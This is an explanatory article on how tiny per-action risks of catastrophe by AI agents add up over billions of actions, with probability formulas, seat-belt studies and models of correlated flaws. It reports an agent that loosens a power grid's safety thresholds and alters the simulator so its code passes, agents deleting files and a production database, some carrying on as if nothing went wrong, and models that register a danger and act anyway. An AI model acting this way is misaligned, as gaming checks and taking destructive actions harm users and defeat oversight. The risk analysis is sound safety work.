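# How tiny per-action risks of catastrophe add up across billions of AI agent actions

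## Per-action risk, exposure and the chance of at least one catastrophe

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by itself. The model picks a step, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next one. Agents write and run code, send messages, edit files and fill in forms on websites. Nearly all of these steps do no harm, but some carry a very small chance of doing great harm, and agents take so many steps that these chances can add up. A step with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe looks safe on its own. After a million such steps, if each goes right or wrong independently of the others, at least one catastrophe is more likely than not. Engineers, insurers and road-safety researchers used this ordinary probability reasoning long before anyone applied it to software agents.

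### Terms

An *action* is one step by which an agent affects something outside itself, such as running a command or sending a message. Researchers usually count actions in *tool calls*, which are the model's requests to use an outside program. The count is rough because a call that only reads a web page changes nothing, while one call can start a script that deletes ten thousand files. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, distinguishes perception tools from action tools and treats a shift towards action tools as one factor that amplifies risk.

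A *run* is all the actions an agent takes on one task; many papers call it a trajectory. *Exposure*, written n, is the number of actions being counted, such as those one agent takes in an afternoon or all agents worldwide take in a year. The *per-action probability*, written p, is the average chance that one action causes a catastrophe. This average combines actions with very different risks, such as editing a shopping list and changing the settings of a hospital's servers.

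The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a *catastrophe* in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) as an event that people would refuse to accept even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his model, an agent that produces one catastrophic run has failed, whatever it achieved before. The definition sets no minimum size. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a larger example. A coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages few and for code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. So the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

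Analysts differ on which causes to count. In its April 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, includes harm that is a side effect of misaligned action but excludes "honest mistakes". Here the per-action probability p covers both, because the damage is the same. The paper on the energy grid argues that catastrophe comes from competence, since an agent acting at random would hardly get a code change accepted, let alone bring down a grid. That seems right where people check the agent's work, but a blunder may be enough where an agent can delete things directly.

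### A clean-up command

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free disk space on a company server. The agent finds a folder of old temporary files and prepares a command to delete it. The folder almost certainly holds only leftovers, but the deletion could endanger lives if the server controls something that lives depend on, and either another program still reads a file in the folder or a blank setting points the command at the wrong folder. The agent mentions this risk in its written reasoning, judges it tiny and runs the command. Suppose the chance is one in a billion.

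Every part of this choice is easy to defend. The developer asked for the space, a full disk can stop the server, and inspecting every file would take longer than the job deserves. An agent that asked permission for each deletion would soon lose its users. Some researchers already treat excess caution as a fault. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) tests coding agents for unnecessary defensive work, meaning steps that guard against a risk more than the available evidence calls for. Its scheme follows the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, in which accepting a risk is one proper response.

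OpenAI warned in the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour by coding agents, distinguishes deleting generated temporary files, which a user may have asked for, from deleting unrelated files in the shared temporary folder, which counts as unintended excess. An agent has to tell the two kinds of file apart and will sometimes get it wrong.

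Matt Shumer, head of OthersideAI, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up task. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post that collects this and similar cases, found no reports of deletion from users who had kept on the tool's sandbox (a restricted area that limits what the agent can touch) or its requests for approval. So p depends on the permissions people give an agent as well as on the model. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined a larger set of reports of file damage. Of these, 39% involved deletion, sometimes of entire drives, and in 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Collections like these include only failures, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate without a count of the clean-ups that went well.

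The losses are also far smaller than those from a grid failure. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, along with its backups, in a single call. This caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The data was eventually recovered, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*.

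The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had "guessed instead of verifying", but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what produced the action. Text that names the danger before the model acts is stronger evidence that it recognised the risk. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and found that they saw the evidence of harm, recognised it and often acted anyway, although they refused the same harm when someone stated it in words. In an incident that Anthropic analysed, researchers edited the record to make clear that the systems under attack were real; the model raised its estimate of real harm slightly and continued, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. Neither case involved odds near one in a billion, but in both a model registered a danger in its text and went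 ahead, which is all that the clean-up case requires.

People also ignore very small risks. The philosopher Martin Smith describes a short, familiar drive on which he would ignore the chance of causing a fatal crash because it is too small to be worth factoring into his decision. Risk managers call such a risk *de minimis* and ignore bad outcomes whose probability falls below a set threshold. Smith notes that the practice is controversial. It becomes a problem when somebody repeats the same drive, or the same deletion, very many times, because the small risks add up.

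### Throwing a die

The chance of no six in one throw of a die is 5/6. Throws don't affect each other, so the chance of no six is 5/6 × 5/6 in two throws and (5/6)ⁿ in n throws. The chance of at least one six is therefore 1 − (5/6)ⁿ. This is 52% for four throws, 84% for ten and 99% for 25, and it never reaches 100%. For agents, a throw is an action, a six is a catastrophe, and 5/6 becomes 1 − p, where p is the chance that a single action causes a catastrophe.

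People often add the chances up, which overstates the risk. For six throws of a die, adding gives a 100% chance of at least one six, but the formula gives 66.5%. The sum, which is one, is the average number of sixes in six throws. Some sets of six throws contain two or three sixes and others contain none, so the average can be one even though a six isn't certain.

### Chance, expected number and harm

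That average is the *expected number* of events, which for agents is np. Unlike a probability, it can exceed 1. Sixty throws of a die yield ten sixes on average, while the chance of at least one six is 99.998%. When np is small, the two quantities are nearly equal. A million deletions, each with a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, give an expected number of 0.001 and a chance of at least one catastrophe of about 0.0009995. Writers therefore often use one for the other, which is harmless until np comes close to 1.

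Whether the expected number of catastrophes or the chance of at least one matters depends on what people do after the first event. If agents keep working after a catastrophe, more can follow, and the expected number counts them. If the first catastrophe or near miss leads a developer to switch everything off, the remaining actions never take place. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out how a developer might justify deploying an advanced system, uses the chance of at least one, defined as the probability that at least one part of the system causes an unacceptable outcome during deployment. For deliberate attempts by a system to cause such an outcome, it multiplies the chance that at least one competent attempt occurs by the chance that, given this, an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. The second factor is small only if developers respond strongly to a failed attempt, and the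 paper takes the extreme case of a developer who withdraws every system until the safety case has passed a new review.

The harm per event is a separate quantity. Derek Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, granted that a one-in-a-million risk of killing a single person may not deserve a thought, then asked whether a nuclear engineer would be irrational to worry about the same odds of killing a million. The probability is the same in both cases, but the expected number of deaths is one-millionth in the first and one in the second. John Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, argues that the option most likely to turn out best may be the wrong one if it also creates a small chance of a great disaster. Deleting the folder at once is such an option. It turns out best in all but one case in a billion, but that doesn't settle whether it was worth doing without looking inside first.

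Gregory Lewis, in *Most\*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian* (2023), has some sympathy with ignoring extremely small chances whatever the stakes, since multiplying a minuscule probability by an astronomical stake can justify almost anything. He suggests, conservatively, that ordinary prudence applies to risks above one in a million. But he also points out that anyone can divide a risk into pieces that each fall below that line. For example, he roughly estimates 8 serious injuries per million crossings of a British road without looking, guessing that not looking makes the crossing a hundred times more dangerous. The risk from one such crossing is small, but someone who did it daily for fifty years would have about a 14% chance of at least one serious injury. Lewis concludes that a risk deserves attention if it exceeds one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it. By that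 standard, whether a one-in-a-billion risk from a deletion deserves attention depends on how many similar deletions agents carry out.

### Single trips and a lifetime of driving

Road safety shows the same contrast with measured figures. In *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage* (1978), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked why so few American motorists wore seat belts when most knew that belts worked. They combined accident statistics with a 1969 national survey, which put the yearly total at about 163 billion person trips (a person trip is one person's journey in a car or truck). They estimated that about 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and about 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury, meaning one that lasts beyond the day of the crash.

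The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. Substituting 1 − 1/3,500,000 for 5/6 and 40,000 for n in the formula for the die gives a lifetime chance of a fatal accident of about 1%. The chance of at least one disabling injury is about 33%, while the expected number of such injuries is 0.4, so the two quantities already differ. Slovic and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume accidents occur randomly and independently. This is a simplification, because a driver who speeds on one trip probably speeds on the next. Accidents are then concentrated among fewer people, and the share of drivers with at least one injury is somewhat below 33%.

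The psychologists explained the missing belts partly by experience, since drivers who don't buckle up save a little effort on every safe trip, while those who do get nothing for it. People also have limited attention for dangers, so they tend to ignore those with probabilities near zero. The psychologists supported this with an earlier experiment in which players ran an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. The average loss from each hazard was $495, and each policy cost $500. 73% of players insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm. The players gave more weight to the probability of a loss than to its size.

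Slovic and colleagues then randomly divided 79 volunteers, most of them students, into two groups. One group read the odds per trip, with a statement that these were too small to make seat belts necessary. The other read the odds over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, with a statement that these were high enough to make belts important. Only 10% of the single-trip group (4 of 41) thought the information would change their use of belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear them more. Support for compulsory protection, by belt or air bag, was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. When everyone later saw both arguments, 80% found the lifetime one more convincing. The study is small, and it measured what people said they would do, which the researchers caution may not last through years of safe trips. Because each group also read a different statement about belts,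 the study cannot separate the effect of the odds from that of the statements. The results still fit the idea that the same risk persuades people more when they see it added up.

Slovic and colleagues also observed that motorists consider a single trip, while safety officials consider a whole population taking many trips, for whom any rise in seat belt use is certain to save lives. They thought both views had some justification. The same difference applies directly to AI. An agent about to delete a folder is in the motorist's position, and the developer whose model runs on thousands of machines is in the official's, but without the equivalent of the accident records and travel survey that officials had in 1978.

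The chance that AI agents cause at least one catastrophe depends on three uncertain quantities. The per-action probability p is hard to measure because the event has to be extremely rare for anyone to consider the agent safe. The exposure n is easier to count, but only the actions that could do grave harm matter. The third quantity is dependence, or how much one failure makes others more likely. Two strangers' crashes on different roads are mostly unrelated, but many agents run copies of the same model. *How are AI agents used?* notes that agents' actions are often more correlated than those of the people they replace, because their training is similar. A flaw shared by all the copies could cause thousands of tasks to fail in one afternoon, or go unnoticed through all of them.

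## The arithmetic when every action is independent

Copies of the same model are unlikely to fail independently, but the independent case gives a baseline for judging how much difference shared faults make.

### The formula and its approximation

If each of n independent actions has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

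This is awkward to compute for tiny values of p because a spreadsheet keeps only about 15 digits of a number. If p is one in 100,000 trillion, the spreadsheet rounds 1 − p to exactly 1 and returns a risk of zero, however many actions there are.

A simpler expression avoids the problem. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives −0.105 for the logarithm of 1 − 0.1 and −0.0010005 for that of 1 − 0.001. The paper uses the same formula to study how long a civilisation lasts once many people each hold a weapon that could end it. The logarithm of (1 − p)ⁿ is n times that of 1 − p, or very nearly −np. So (1 − p)ⁿ is very nearly e⁻ⁿᵖ, where e is about 2.718, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is approximately 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ.

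This expression depends only on np, the expected number of catastrophes. A million actions with a one-in-a-million risk each and a trillion actions with a one-in-a-trillion risk each both have an expected number of 1, so both give a chance of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of at least one catastrophe.

The approximation is accurate whenever p is small, whatever the size of n. It is always slightly low, by at most about a fifth of p. For four throws of the die, it gives 49% instead of 52%. When p is one in a million, the error is below one in five million, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty about p.

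### Actions with different risks

Real actions don't all carry the same risk p. If their risks are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and when each risk is small, ln(1 − pᵢ) is about −pᵢ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 1 − exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)), where p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ is the expected number of catastrophes. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age, takes the same step when it adds up the logarithms for each moment at which a person could die and replaces them with the plain probabilities when these are small.

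An action that can't cause a catastrophe adds nothing to the sum. Suppose agents take a billion actions in a day, of which 999 million only read web pages and carry no risk, while one million are commands with a one-in-a-million risk each. The expected number of catastrophes is 1 and the chance of at least one is 63%, just as if all billion actions had a risk of one in a billion. Including harmless actions therefore doesn't change the result, as long as p and n refer to the same set of actions. Measuring p on the dangerous commands and multiplying it by all billion actions gives an expected number of 1,000, which is a thousand times too high. If p is averaged over all actions but n counts only the dangerous commands, the result is 0.001, a thousand times too low.

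The approximation also works only if every risk is small, which a small average doesn't guarantee. If one of the billion actions is certain to cause a catastrophe and the others are harmless, the risks still sum to 1, but the chance of catastrophe is 100% rather than 63%. Sotos makes the same point about weapons, arguing that one person who acquires the means to end civilisation intending to use it outweighs any number of careful owners.

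### A billion actions a day

The table below assumes a billion actions a day, or about 11,600 a second. This is a round figure for illustration, not a measured count.

| Per-action probability p | Average wait | Chance in a day | Chance in a week | Chance in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 86 seconds | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
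| 1 in a billion | 1 day | 63% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.7 years | 0.1% | 0.7% | 31% | 97% |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 2,700 years | 0.0001% | 0.0007% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The average wait for a catastrophe, in days, is 1/p divided by the number of actions per day, where p is the risk per action. Actual waits vary widely. At a risk of one in a billion and a billion actions a day, the average is one catastrophe a day, but 37% of days have none and 26% have two or more. The same table works for other volumes, because ten times the volume has the same effect as ten times the risk.

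A single user is unlikely ever to see a catastrophe. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, would run for about 2,700 years on average before causing one. A million such agents would take a billion actions a day and together cause an average of one catastrophe a day.

If each action has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe reaches 1% after about 0.01/p actions, 50% after about 0.69/p and 95% after about 3/p. Sotos found the same proportions in years rather than actions, with 95% taking 4.3 times as long to reach as 50%, and 1% taking about one-seventieth as long. At a risk of one in a trillion per action and a billion actions a day, the chance reaches 1% after ten days, 50% after a little under two years and 95% after about eight years.

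### How low the per-action risk must be

The formula also gives the highest acceptable p if people will accept a chance c of at least one catastrophe over n actions. It is −ln(1 − c)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. A billion actions a day is 365 billion a year, so for a yearly chance of 1%, p can be at most 0.01005 divided by 365 billion, or about one in 36 trillion.

This limit applies to the average over all actions. If only one action in a thousand could do grave harm, those actions could each carry a risk of one in 36 billion, provided the others carried none. Limiting the sum also works when failures share causes, because the chance of at least one catastrophe never exceeds the sum of the separate chances.

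Sotos calculated how small each person's risk would have to be in a future where a million hospital workers routinely engineer viruses to treat patients. To keep the chance of ending civilisation to 1% over ten years, each worker's yearly chance of causing it would have to be below one in a billion, which he calls "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature". Machines are not limited by human nature, and some computer hardware has error rates far below one in 36 trillion. But that hardware does simple operations such as adding two numbers, whereas an agent has to judge whether a folder is safe to delete.

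In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, the computer scientist Gerrit Großmann (2026) argues that even near-perfect alignment, meaning AI systems that almost always act as people intend, may not be good enough, partly because a very small failure rate still produces many failures over millions of uses. He concludes that nobody can assume that making individual failures rare enough would solve the problem in practice. The arithmetic supports the warning but doesn't establish the conclusion, since some value of p is low enough for any given volume and period. If p were one in a quadrillion, for instance, a billion actions a day for ten years would carry only a 0.4% chance of catastrophe. Whether developers can reach such a rate, or tell that they have, is a question for measurement. Großmann also gives reasons that don't depend on repetition. A system that copies itself could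 spread one failure to many others, and competition could favour systems that perform well but are less aligned, which would raise p over time.

### Growing volume

The table assumes a constant number of actions per day. If the number instead grows at a constant percentage rate from one billion to seven billion a day over a year, the daily average is (7 − 1)/ln 7, or 3.08 billion. This is below the midpoint of four billion because most of the growth comes late in the year. At a risk of one in a trillion per action, the expected number of catastrophes in the year is 1.13, compared with 0.365 at a constant one billion actions a day, and the chance of at least one rises from 31% to about 67.5%. Sotos derives the general formula for a growing number of people who can cause a disaster.

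A second year of sevenfold growth would start at seven billion actions a day, and the chance of a catastrophe in that year would be 99.96%. With this growth, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after nine and a half months and 97% after about 19 months, compared with 23 months and ten years at constant volume. Even slow growth has a large effect over long periods. In Sotos's model, growth of 1% a year cuts a median survival time of 600 years to about 190. He warns that steady growth produces nonsensical numbers if it continues for long. Ten years of sevenfold growth would multiply the volume by about 280 million, so the calculation is useful for a few years at most.

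### Is catastrophe certain in the long run?

People applied the argument from repetition to nuclear weapons before they applied it to AI agents. Martin Hellman, a professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, argued that a third world war was inevitable if people did not change their thinking, and that the only way out was a world in which war was totally unthinkable. He is right mathematically if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) shows that if the yearly chance of survival is constant and below 100%, the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

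The same is true of agents. If p never drops below some fixed floor above zero and the actions continue without end, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, (1 − p)ⁿ, shrinks towards zero and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. How long that takes depends on p and the rate of actions. If p is one in a quadrillion and agents take a billion actions a day, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% after about 1,900 years. Claiming that catastrophe is certain within a period people care about therefore requires an estimate of p.

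If the risk per action has no floor above zero, an eventual catastrophe may not be certain. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of technologies that could end civilisation, shows that survival is possible if and only if the risk summed over all future time is finite. Likewise, for independent actions that each have a risk below 100%, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is below 100% exactly when the risks of all future actions add up to a finite number.

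Suppose p starts at one in a trillion and halves every year, while volume stays at a billion actions a day. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.365 in the first year, 0.1825 in the second, about 0.09 in the third and so on. Over all future years these add up to 0.73, twice the first year's figure. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is therefore 1 − e⁻⁰·⁷³, or 52%. The first year accounts for 31 percentage points of this, and all later years together for 21. If p had stayed at one in a trillion, the chance would have reached 97% within ten years.

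Eubanks calls such a total the *years at risk*, meaning the number of years at the first year's level of risk that would add up to all future risk. If each year's risk is a fixed fraction b of the previous year's, the total is 1/(1 − b), which is two years when the risk halves annually. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* reports that the physicist Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, made the same calculation for nuclear war. He found that if the probability is 1% this year and falls each year to 80% of the previous year's, the probability for all time is 5%, because the years at risk are 1/(1 − 0.8), or five. Garwin's example counts against Hellman's demand for a world in which war is unthinkable, because the total is only 5% even though the risk never reaches zero in any year.

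The expected number of catastrophes can be finite and still large. If p starts at one in a billion and halves every year, the expected number over all time is 730, and the chance of at least one is below 1 by less than one part in 10³⁰⁰. The starting risk matters as much as the rate of decline. If p starts at one in ten trillion, the same halving gives a 7% chance of at least one catastrophe.

A decline in risk can also be too slow to stop the long-run chance of catastrophe from approaching 100%. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom the forum post *What is existential security?* quotes, writes that humanity need not bring its risk of destruction to zero, but should bring this century's risk down to a very low level and then "keep gradually reducing it". If the risk in year two is half that of year one, in year three a third, and so on, the sum of the yearly risks still grows without limit. Starting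 from the 0.365 of the example above, the chance of at least one catastrophe passes 95% after roughly 2,000 years and keeps rising towards 100%. If the risk instead falls with the square of the year, to a quarter in year two and a ninth in year three, the sum is finite and the chance levels off at about 45%.

Eubanks gives an example of how safeguards could make the risk fall fast enough. He imagines data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year. The owner adds one more drive every year, replaces any that fail and loses the data only if all the drives fail in the same year. That chance is 50% in the first year, 25% in the second and 12.5% in the third. The data then has a 28.9% chance of lasting for ever. (The approximation would give 37%, because the early risks are too large for it.) But this works only if the drives fail independently. If there is also a constant yearly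 chance, however small, of something destroying all the drives at once, such as a giant comet, the chance of the data lasting for ever falls back to zero. For agents, a comparable event would be a fault that gets past every safeguard, including any added later.

### Learning from near misses

Developers can object that p won't stay fixed, because they learn from failures. If an agent deletes a database, the developer finds out why, and the next version asks before deleting databases. Near misses could provide many such lessons. If there are a thousand for every catastrophe, and each action has a one in a trillion chance of causing a catastrophe, a billion actions a day would produce, on average, one near miss a day and about a thousand before the first catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that people become willing to give up more consumption for safety as they grow richer,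 so under a well-chosen policy, risk can rise for a while and then fall quickly enough to leave some chance of lasting survival.

Learning works best when near misses resemble the catastrophe. Eubanks describes a game in which a player survives by acting on odd-numbered turns and dies by acting on even ones. A player who has learned this rule does well until turn 999, when the rule fails without warning and everyone who acts dies. A developer is better off than that player if small versions of a failure tend to come before large ones, as lost databases may come before damage to systems that keep people alive.

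Sotos answers a similar objection, that no technology can threaten civilisation for long because people will develop defences. He replies that threats can come one after another, each needing its own defence. If living things are open to a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, the danger lasts a million years. A defence also has to reach the people it protects, and somebody has to decide to use it in time. Sotos admits that these points are speculative, but they carry over to agents, since a rule about deleting databases doesn't stop an agent from loosening a power grid's safety thresholds.

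Even when learning works, it has to outpace growth by enough to keep cumulative risk finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by multiplying a technology factor, which raises risk, by a safety factor, which falls as safety measures improve. The safety factor falls to a quarter of its starting value after one year, a ninth after two and a sixteenth after three. If the technology factor rises with the square root of time, with time starting at one, cumulative risk is finite. If it rises with time to the power 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite, although safety improves at the same pace. Suppose the technology factor is the volume of actions, the safety factor is p, and the expected rate starts at 0.365 catastrophes a year. With the slower growth, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 52%. With the faster growth, it is 82% within ten years and 99.9% within a century.

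More actions also mean more near misses, so growth might speed up learning. Suppose that p halves every time the total number of actions ever taken doubles. Each doubling then brings twice as many actions as the one before, at half the risk per action, so it adds the same expected number of catastrophes. If the total starts at 365 billion actions and p at one in a trillion, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 22% per doubling. If the total grew sevenfold each year, the chance would be about 51% every year. The expected number of catastrophes over all time is finite only if p more than halves with each doubling.

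*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the danger of developing advanced AI as a monthly risk that safety research reduces. The total risk converts to a probability in the same way as np, so a risk of 1% a month gives a probability of about 11% over a year. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at any given level of capability to about 36% of what it was. If the per-action risk of agents fell that fast, cumulative risk would stay finite as long as the volume of actions grew less than about 2.8-fold a year. With sevenfold growth, the expected number of catastrophes would rise about 2.5-fold each year. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates, so they illustrate how safety research and growth in volume interact but don't show which is faster.

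Even if p falls every year, it can fall too late to prevent a catastrophe. If p starts at one in a trillion and halves every year while volume rises sevenfold a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 67.5% by the end of the first year and 99.4% by the end of the second. Volume can't grow at that rate for long, and once it levels off, the yearly halving makes the remaining risk finite. But in this example, a catastrophe will almost certainly have happened by then.

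## The arithmetic when actions share causes

If a billion independent actions each carry a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. If the actions share causes, that chance can be almost anything, even with the same number of actions and the same risk per action. The expected number of catastrophes is still 1.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

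The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be smaller than the p of the riskiest single action, since a catastrophe from that action is enough. It also can't be larger than the sum of all the p's, because that sum counts every outcome with a catastrophe at least once. For a billion actions at one in a billion each, the chance therefore lies between one in a billion and 1.

Both ends of this range are possible. The chance of at least one catastrophe is one in a billion if every action depends on the same event, so that either all billion cause a catastrophe or none does. It is 1 if exactly one action must fail, as in a lottery with a billion tickets and one guaranteed winner. But one lottery win rules out all the others, and there is no obvious reason why one agent's failure would prevent others.

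The upper limit is informative when the sum is small. For a million such actions, the chance is at most 0.1%, however closely the failures are linked. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, applies the limit to security software in which a language model classifies network traffic in one step and identifies the type of attack in the next. Keeping the chance of any error in a three-step chain below 10%, without assuming anything about how the errors are related, requires each step to err at most 3.3% of the time. Li notes that steps held to this limit pass far more cases to a human than necessary.

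Once the sum reaches 1, the upper limit no longer rules out any probability. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, show this for a chain of four agents that each succeed 75% of the time. Their four 25% chances of failure sum to 1, so if nothing is known about how the failures depend on one another, the guaranteed minimum chance that all four agents succeed is zero.

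### Why positive correlation lowers the chance of at least one

Suppose a shared cause gives every action a two-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe on half of all days, and actions carry no risk on the other days. With a billion actions a day, the expected number of catastrophes is 2 on a bad day and 0 on a good one, or 1 on average. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 86% on a bad day and zero on a good one, or 43% on average. If the actions were independent and each had a one-in-a-billion risk, the chance would be 63% every day, because the same expected number of catastrophes would be spread over more days.

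The general reason is that the chance of no catastrophe, e⁻ⁿᵖ, falls steeply at first as np grows and then flattens out. On a curve of that shape, the average of the values at two points is higher than the value at their midpoint. In the example, the chance of none is 1 on a good day and 0.135 on a bad one, which averages 0.568, while the curve at the average np of 1 gives only 0.368. This is *Jensen's inequality*, and it means that if actions share an uncertain level of risk and are otherwise independent, the chance of no catastrophe is at least as high as the formula for independent actions gives. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a system of three agents. Over the ten inputs it considers, putting a single failure rate into the formula understates reliability only slightly, but over a billion actions the gap can be very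 large.

*A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) proves a more general result. It calls a set of variables *associated* if any two quantities calculated from them that never fall when one of the variables rises have a covariance of zero or more, meaning that the two quantities don't tend to move in opposite directions. For agents, each action can be a variable with the value 1 if it is safe and 0 if it causes a catastrophe. Association then implies that the chance that all the actions are safe is at least the chance that action 1 is safe times the chance that all the others are. Repeating this step for the other actions shows that the chance that all of them are safe is at least (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula for independent actions. So if the actions are associated, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most 63%. Esary, Proschan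 and Walkup published the theory more fully in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967).

Association is a stronger condition than positive correlation between every two actions. Li gives an example with three events that each have a 50% chance. Any two of them happen together 27% of the time, slightly more than the 25% for independent events. Two different cases fit these figures. If there is a 4% chance that none happens, a 69% chance that exactly one does and a 27% chance that all three do, the chance of at least one is 96%. If there is a 27% chance that none happens, a 69% chance that exactly two do and a 4% chance that all three do, the chance of at least one is 73%. Independence gives 87.5%, so the true chance can be higher or lower than that even when every pair is positively correlated.

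Bhardwaj and colleagues consider three agents that each succeed 60% of the time, any two of which succeed together 46.5% of the time. A standard statistical model fitted to these figures gives a 39.2% chance that all three succeed, but another pattern that fits them exactly gives 33.0%. They warn that if the standard model is wrong, collecting more data makes its estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the truth.

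The expected number of catastrophes doesn't depend on correlation, because averages add up whether or not the events are related. It equals the chance of at least one catastrophe times the average number when there is at least one. So if correlation halves the chance of any catastrophe, it doubles the average number when there is at least one.

### A hidden flaw

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw. If it has the flaw, one action in 10 million causes a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, no action does. The average p is 1% of one in 10 million, or one in a billion, so the expected number over a billion actions is still 1. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 1%, because catastrophes happen only if the model has the flaw, in which case there would be about 100.

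Further actions hardly change the 1% chance of a catastrophe. At a billion actions a day, a flawed model causes its first catastrophe after about 14 minutes on average, so the chance is close to 1% within an hour and stays there for as long as the model is in use. If the actions were independent, the chance would keep rising towards certainty.

A quick reaction therefore helps far more against a shared flaw than against independent failures. If people switch off all agents immediately after the first catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes falls from 1 to 0.63 in the independent case and to 0.01 in the hidden-flaw case. If they need an hour to react, the hidden-flaw figure is about 0.05. These figures assume people notice the harm at once. If the harm takes a day to show, all 100 catastrophes from the flaw may already have happened.

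The 1% applies to one model, and developers keep releasing new ones. With a new model every month, each with an independent 1% chance of such a flaw, the chance of at least one flawed model is 11% after a year and 50% after a little under six years. But successive models share much of their training data and methods, so a flaw in one may carry over to the next. That would make a flaw somewhere in the series less likely but longer-lasting.

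The number of models in use at the same time has a similar effect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers could cover AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. It warns that a flaw one of them accidentally introduces could quickly spread to every application built on its models. Suppose three models each take a third of the billion actions and each has an independent 1% chance of the flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is about 3%, and each flawed model causes about 33 catastrophes instead of 100. Using several providers makes at least one catastrophe more likely but limits how many a single flaw can cause.

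### An uncertain per-action risk

In the simplest case, we are uncertain about p only because we don't know whether a flaw is present. More often, people can name a range of values for p and say roughly how plausible each one is. Statisticians often describe this kind of uncertainty with a *gamma distribution*, which has a mean and a shape parameter a. When a is large, p is almost certainly close to the mean. When a is small, p is probably far below the mean but has a small chance of being far above it. The standard deviation of p is the mean divided by the square root of a, so it equals the mean when a is 1 and is ten times the mean when a is 0.01.

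If the actions are independent once p is known, the chance of no catastrophe is the average of e⁻ⁿᵖ over this distribution. That average is (1 + np/a)⁻ᵃ, where p now stands for the mean. As a grows, this approaches e⁻ⁿᵖ, the result for a known p. A *beta distribution*, which Tunctürk and colleagues use for the failure rates of their agents, gives almost the same result when the mean is tiny. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe.

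| Expected number np | p known | a = 1 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 21% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 60% | 11% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | 80% | 17% |

Uncertainty makes little difference when np is much smaller than a. When np is larger, uncertainty can greatly slow the rise in risk. For example, with a = 0.01, taking a thousand times as many actions raises the chance of catastrophe only from 4.5% to 11%.

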